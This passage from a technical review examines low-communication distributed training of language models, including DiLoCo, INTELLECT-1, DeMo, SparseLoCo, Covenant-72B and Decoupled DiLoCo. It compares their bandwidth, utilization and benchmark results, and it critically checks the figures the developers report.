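At H = 125, the interval that gave the better model, each spell of training would last about 17 minutes, and a 300-second exchange would take up 23% of the time instead of 6.9%. The reported utilization of 90–95% therefore applies only to the setting with a perplexity of 11.14. The 6.9% also excludes the time the fastest worker spent waiting for slower ones, which had the same graphics cards but different processors and memory.

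The paper's main abstract highlights the high utilization and the scaling to a billion weights. Prime Intellect wrote a more cautious abstract for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describing DiLoCo as effective "in specific scenarios" but not necessarily a replacement for data-parallel training, because it is less compute-efficient over shorter runs. This matches the experiments better, since utilization measures how busy the hardware is, and training can make less progress per step even when utilization is high.

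### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's next model had 10 billion weights. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes its training on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words) over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed machines in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with four workers and grew to as many as 14, each with eight H100s. Links between workers ranged from 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s.

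The workers exchanged pseudo-gradients every 100 steps, a cautious choice compared with DiLoCo's 500. They also rounded each number from 32 bits to 8. For each block of weights, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets and sent only each entry's bucket number. The receiving worker replaced that number with the average value in the bucket. Workers did the additions at full precision and rounded only what they sent, so that rounding errors wouldn't build up in the sums. Sending messages a quarter of the size, a hundredth as often, gives the 400-fold reduction in traffic that Jaghouar and colleagues report. Compared with data-parallel training that sends 16-bit gradients, the reduction would be 200-fold.

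One hundred steps took about 38 minutes, and the time for an exchange depended on how far apart the workers were.

| Location of workers | Median exchange | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| Three continents | 469 s | 83.0% |

The waiting-time formula gives almost exactly these percentages. They are lower than the 98% that Prime Intellect announced at the launch, when it expected exchanges to take less than a minute. The percentage would be even lower on home connections. With 14 workers, each has to upload about 19 gigabytes per exchange, which would take 25 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. A worker on such a connection would spend about 40% of its time waiting, even with eight H100s.

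Workers joined and left throughout the run, mostly without harm. New workers had to download the current model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues first let the other workers keep training during the download, but saw small jumps in the new workers' loss, so they paused the others instead. Once, 4 of 12 workers disappeared together, and the team chose to restart from a saved copy. DeepMind's test with missed exchanges didn't cover this case, because its workers kept training and could contribute what they had learned in a later round.

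#### The quality of the model

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes the method as "delivering comparable performance" to data-parallel training at this scale. The evidence is indirect, because Jaghouar and colleagues compared the model with older open models of similar size trained in single data centres. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on exam questions (MMLU), everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school science (ARC-Challenge).

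| Model | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scored slightly higher than LLaMA-7B on two of these tests and clearly lower on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B, which is only somewhat larger and was trained on the same amount of text, scored higher than INTELLECT-1 on all three. The run therefore produced a working model of roughly the quality expected in early 2023. It is not possible to tell from these scores how much DiLoCo lowered the model's quality, because the models also differ in training text and architecture. Measuring that would require a second 10-billion-weight run on the same data with ordinary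 data-parallel training, which Prime Intellect did not do.

### Why Prime Intellect replaced Hivemind

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with its own new framework, Prime, instead of Hivemind. Prime used PyTorch and Gloo, a communication library from Meta. The company didn't directly explain the change, but its documents suggest several likely reasons.

Memory was the clearest obstacle to using Hivemind for a 10-billion-weight model. At 16 bytes per weight, training such a model takes about 160 gigabytes, twice what one H100 holds, so each worker had to divide the model among its eight cards. In the OpenDiLoCo experiments, Prime Intellect had found that Hivemind's averaging code didn't work with models divided this way, and had kept a full copy on every card, which was possible with 1.1 billion weights.

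Speed was probably another reason. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, reports using up to 40 times more of the available bandwidth than OpenDiLoCo had, partly by opening several connections at once. The company also wanted to send 8-bit numbers and add them in 32 bits, and wrote its own all-reduce because it found no communication library that supported this.

The new software relied on Gloo, which, unlike Hivemind, expects all machines to be on one private network. The team therefore had to connect them through a virtual private network, which became a bottleneck between continents. Jaghouar and colleagues thought training would have been faster with an all-reduce that worked over public internet addresses, as Hivemind's does.

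To fix this, Prime Intellect built its own replacement for Gloo instead of returning to Hivemind. Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues (2025) introduced the replacement, PCCL, which works over the public internet, in *Prime Collective Communications Library*. They credit Hivemind with letting workers come and go, but object that its workers' results agree only approximately. In PCCL, every worker computes a short fingerprint of its weights, and any worker whose fingerprint differs from the others' downloads a correct copy.

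PCCL also has a central coordinator, although it doesn't handle the gradients. A year earlier, Prime Intellect had listed the lack of a central coordinator among Hivemind's advantages. Keiblinger and colleagues explain that their earlier attempts had let workers join at any moment, which created too many possible failures to handle. PCCL lets new workers join only at a fixed point in the training loop, after the existing workers have voted. This explanation came months after INTELLECT-1, so it accounts better for PCCL's design than for the original decision to leave Hivemind. The performance tests compare PCCL with Gloo, not with Hivemind. PCCL outperformed Gloo by 4–14% when each used a single all-reduce.

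Prime Intellect no longer maintains OpenDiLoCo and directs its users to Prime. After the switch, INTELLECT-1 still used an 8-bit rounding scheme from Hivemind, and Max Ryabinin, one of the library's creators, co-authored its technical report.

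## Later methods and the largest runs across separate sites

INTELLECT-1's workers still sent one number for every weight at each exchange. DeMo and SparseLoCo send only a small selection of numbers. Google's later versions of DiLoCo spread the traffic out and let training continue when some workers are slow or missing.

### DeMo

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, kept the exchange at every step and made the message much smaller. In DeMo, which comes from the company Nous Research, worker i keeps its own momentum sum, Mᵢ, instead of sharing one with the others, and the sums drift apart. One step works as follows:

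1. Worker i adds its new gradient to its sum, Mᵢ ← βMᵢ + Gᵢ, with β = 0.999.
2. It cuts Mᵢ into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 4,096 entries of a block as amounts of 4,096 fixed wave patterns.
3. It sends the k largest amounts from each block, with their positions.
4. It converts what it sent back into ordinary entries, Sᵢ, and subtracts a fraction of them, Mᵢ ← Mᵢ − αSᵢ.
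5. All workers average the amounts they receive, convert the average back into entries M, and update the weights, θ ← θ − η(sign(M) + λθ), where η is the learning rate and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

After step 4, Mᵢ still contains everything the worker has not sent, so it provides error feedback without using extra memory. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, workers kept selecting the same patterns and training got worse. Subtracting a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

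Each wave pattern covers the whole block, so the amounts of just two patterns affect all 4,096 weights. Random patterns worked slightly better than waves but took longer to compute, so the benefit probably comes from spreading each number over many weights rather than from any wave-like structure in the momentum.

Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100 cards. The table shows the larger model's results, with test scores in percent.

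| Method | Sent per card per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data-parallel | 2,417 MB | 43 | 51 | 68 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 47 | 53 | 70 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 44 | 51 | 69 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 41 | 52 | 69 |

With k = 2, DeMo sent 350 times less data than AdamW and reached a lower training loss. AdamW may have been at a disadvantage because in these long runs it used the learning rate recommended for the model family rather than one tuned for the test.

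The saving also applies only to what each worker sends, because every worker still has to download all the others' messages, as with other top-k methods. At each step, a worker on a 100 Mbit/s home connection could send its 6.9 megabytes in about half a second, but would need about 35 seconds to receive the messages from 63 others. Peng and colleagues also describe a version in which a server adds up the messages and returns one bit per weight. For this model, that would be about 150 megabytes, which would take 12 seconds to download.

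In the largest known run with DeMo, Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on its Psyche network. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) list it as trained over the internet by approved participants on 1.2 trillion tokens, but do not describe the hardware. They tested a checkpoint from its first run, and it scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests. It got 24.2% on the MMLU exam questions, about what guessing would give. Without a comparison model trained on the same text, it's impossible to tell whether DeMo, the data or something else caused the low scores. The run shows that DeMo can operate at this size, but does not support the claim that it preserves quality there.

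### SparseLoCo

DeMo's workers still have to communicate at every step. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which applies a similar selection to DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients. Simply adding top-k selection to DiLoCo worked badly, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum kept repeating the few large entries that workers had sent, until these dominated the updates.

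The method drops the outer momentum and uses the stored error instead. After H local steps, worker i has a pseudo-gradient Δᵢ and an error eᵢ left over from earlier rounds. It computes vᵢ = 0.95eᵢ + Δᵢ, sends the largest entries of each 64-by-64 block, rounded to 2 bits, and stores the rest of vᵢ as the new error. The workers average what they receive and subtract the result from the shared weights.

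The formula for vᵢ is the same as the one for momentum, except that the worker removes whatever it sends. To test whether this removal does harm, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo worker its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries after every round. The final loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without outer momentum.

They then compared the methods on a model with 512 million weights and eight workers. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so a difference of 0.01 in loss is a difference of about 1% in perplexity. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

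| Method | Steps between exchanges | Message | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data-parallel | 1 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 15 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 1 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 15 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of data-parallel training while sending almost 900 times less data. In the same comparison, DeMo did much worse than in its developers' tests, where it beat AdamW while sending far fewer entries. The two comparisons used different training data, training lengths and tuning, and each team found its own method best, so neither shows conclusively how good DeMo is.

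An interval of 15 steps is short, and SparseLoCo's results worsen at longer ones. With 50 steps and 32 workers, its best loss was 2.88, better than DiLoCo's 2.93 but about 21% worse than AdamW in perplexity. The gap to AdamW was smaller in a test with 2 billion weights, 16 workers and 50 steps, where SparseLoCo reached 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37 and AdamW 2.34. Workers also had to send a larger share of entries at longer intervals. At 100 steps and eight workers, the best result came from sending a quarter of them.

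### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join without approval, and the Bittensor blockchain recorded them and handled their rewards. Lidin and colleagues expected each worker to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre cards, which ruled out home computers. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but each round used updates from at most 20 workers, and 16.9 on average.

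Some strangers may submit useless or copied work to collect rewards, so a program called a validator measured, on small samples of text, how much each worker's update lowered the loss. It gave a negative score to workers whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, since this suggests that they had not done their own training. The software also rescaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates each round, so spare workers could replace any that left.

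Workers uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and downloaded each other's from there instead of connecting directly. When participation fell below expectations, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps because the run would need more steps to reach its target.

#### Link speeds and utilization

In each round, workers took 30 steps in 20 minutes of computing and then exchanged data. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with no node exceeding 500 Mbit/s down or 110 Mbit/s up. This gives a compute utilization of 94.5%, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, whose model was seven times smaller.

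These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the messages. A worker sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, which is 146 times smaller than sending every entry in 32 bits. For 72 billion weights, each message is still about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other workers at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes, which would put utilization below 70%. If the speeds apply to each of a worker's eight cards rather than to its whole connection, the download takes about 75 seconds, close to the reported time, but the worker needs roughly 4 Gbit/s, far more than most homes have.

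#### Results

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two of similar size, each trained in a single data centre. They tested the models without worked examples in the prompts, so INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those its developers reported.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
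| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and was trained on a little over half as many tokens. Better training text probably explains part of this. The run ended with 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Sarfi and colleagues list an MMLU score of 61.1 for what appears to be a checkpoint from before this phase, which is lower than either data-centre model. As with INTELLECT-1, nobody trained the same model on the same data in one data centre, so the scores can't show how much SparseLoCo lowered the model's quality.

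Every Covenant worker had to hold the full model across its own cards. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) adapted SparseLoCo to models divided into stages, as in SWARM. Each stage computes its own pseudo-gradient and stores its own error, and copies of the same stage exchange compressed updates every H steps. This reduces the traffic between copies of a stage, but not the activations sent between stages.

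### How DiLoCo's loss changes with scale

The best evidence about lost quality comes from smaller controlled experiments. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 10 billion weights with both DiLoCo and data-parallel training. They used Google's own chips and gave both methods the same number of tokens. The DiLoCo runs exchanged updates every 30 steps. For models up to 2.4 billion weights, the team tuned the learning rates and batch size for each setting. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss differed from that of data-parallel training.

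| Weights | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

More workers raise the loss, but less so in larger models. Charles and colleagues summarise the tuned runs with the formula L ≈ 19.226 · N^(−0.0985) · M^(0.0116), where N is the number of weights and M the number of workers. Doubling the number of workers multiplies the loss by 2^0.0116, an increase of 0.8%.

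DiLoCo beats data-parallel training even with one worker, when there is no communication to save, because of the momentum in its outer optimizer. At 10 billion weights, two workers did exactly as well as one, so dividing the work among sites does not lower the loss further.

Charles and colleagues write that DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at 4 and 10 billion weights, as their scaling laws predicted, and this is true for one and two workers. For four workers, their separately fitted curves cross at around 4 billion weights and imply that DiLoCo should be about 0.4% better at 10 billion, but it was 0.29% worse. The difference is small, and the largest models used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, but the missed prediction is a reason not to extend the trend to models a hundred times larger.

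DiLoCo's performance also changed little as batches grew, while data-parallel training soon got worse. A run with larger batches needs fewer sequential steps and can use more machines at once, so it finishes sooner even on fast networks. Charles and colleagues calculated these training times for idealised networks rather than measuring them between real sites.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

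Ordinary DiLoCo leaves the network idle for most of a round and then sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in January 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Workers still exchange each fragment once every H steps, so with 24 fragments and H = 24, they exchange one fragment at every step. If the model has 5 billion 16-bit weights, it takes up 10 gigabytes and each fragment is about 0.4 gigabytes. The total amount of data sent stays the same, but the link needs much less capacity. Workers also continue training while a fragment is in transit, and apply the result a few steps late.

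All workers still have to keep in step, so one failure can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement by adding a central synchronizer. Workers train without pausing and report their progress to it. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer collects it from the workers that are ready and averages their changes, giving more weight to workers that have processed more text. It then applies the outer optimizer and sends back the result. A returning worker copies the current state from another worker and resumes training.

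The synchronizer can proceed with only one worker, but updates based on so few workers are poor. The team tested this with eight workers on two generations of Google's chips, running at different speeds. Waiting for all eight kept the chips doing useful work 84% of the time. Waiting for only one raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period, in which more workers could report while the others kept training, raised the score to 37.0 without any loss of time.

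#### Failures and separate regions

The main test trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using eight workers. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so some chip fails every 26 seconds. The real cluster had only thousands of chips, and the team removed part of the training batch whenever simulated chips failed. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps.

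| Method | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Data-parallel, with failures | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, with failures | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The scores were measured, while the goodput comes from the simulation. The data-parallel system in this comparison, with 58% goodput, could continue with fewer chips after a short reconfiguration. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead shows 27% for data-parallel training, which matches the team's figure for a system that can't continue with fewer chips. Using the lower figure makes the advantage look larger than it is against the system that can.

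Douillard also reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across company data centres in four regions of the United States, over real connections of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training was reportedly more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The announcement is evidence about speed but not quality, because it gives neither the number of tokens nor this model's scores.

Decoupled DiLoCo can lose any worker, but unlike Hivemind, whose peer-to-peer runs don't depend on any one machine, it needs a synchronizer to hold the shared weights and the outer momentum. Google divides the synchronizer among several ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. This makes sense for a company that owns all the machines, but a volunteer project would have to find someone to run and pay for the synchronizer, and all the participants would have to trust that operator. Covenant-72B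 similarly depended on its validator and on Cloudflare's storage, even though anyone could join.

### Comparison with frontier models

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By this rule, Covenant-72B needed 4.8 × 10²³ operations, compared with 8.4 × 10²³ for LLaMA-2-70B. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 80 times as many as Covenant-72B. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used considerably more.

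A model of that size would also need faster links. Charles and colleagues simulated a 405-billion-weight model and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy half the time. Data-parallel training needed 126.5 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo needed 2 Gbit/s with exchanges every 100 steps and 0.7 Gbit/s with exchanges every 300. Companies can easily rent such links between data centres, though they would want their chips busy much more than half the time.

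Companies could also build the links they need. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run near 23 existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and judges it technically feasible. Covenant-72B's 160 cards would have drawn roughly 0.3 megawatts, about one thirty-thousandth as much, assuming 2 kilowatts per card with its server and cooling. Epoch AI's plan uses data-parallel training over a purpose-built network, so its feasibility is little evidence of whether training at that scale would work over the ordinary internet.
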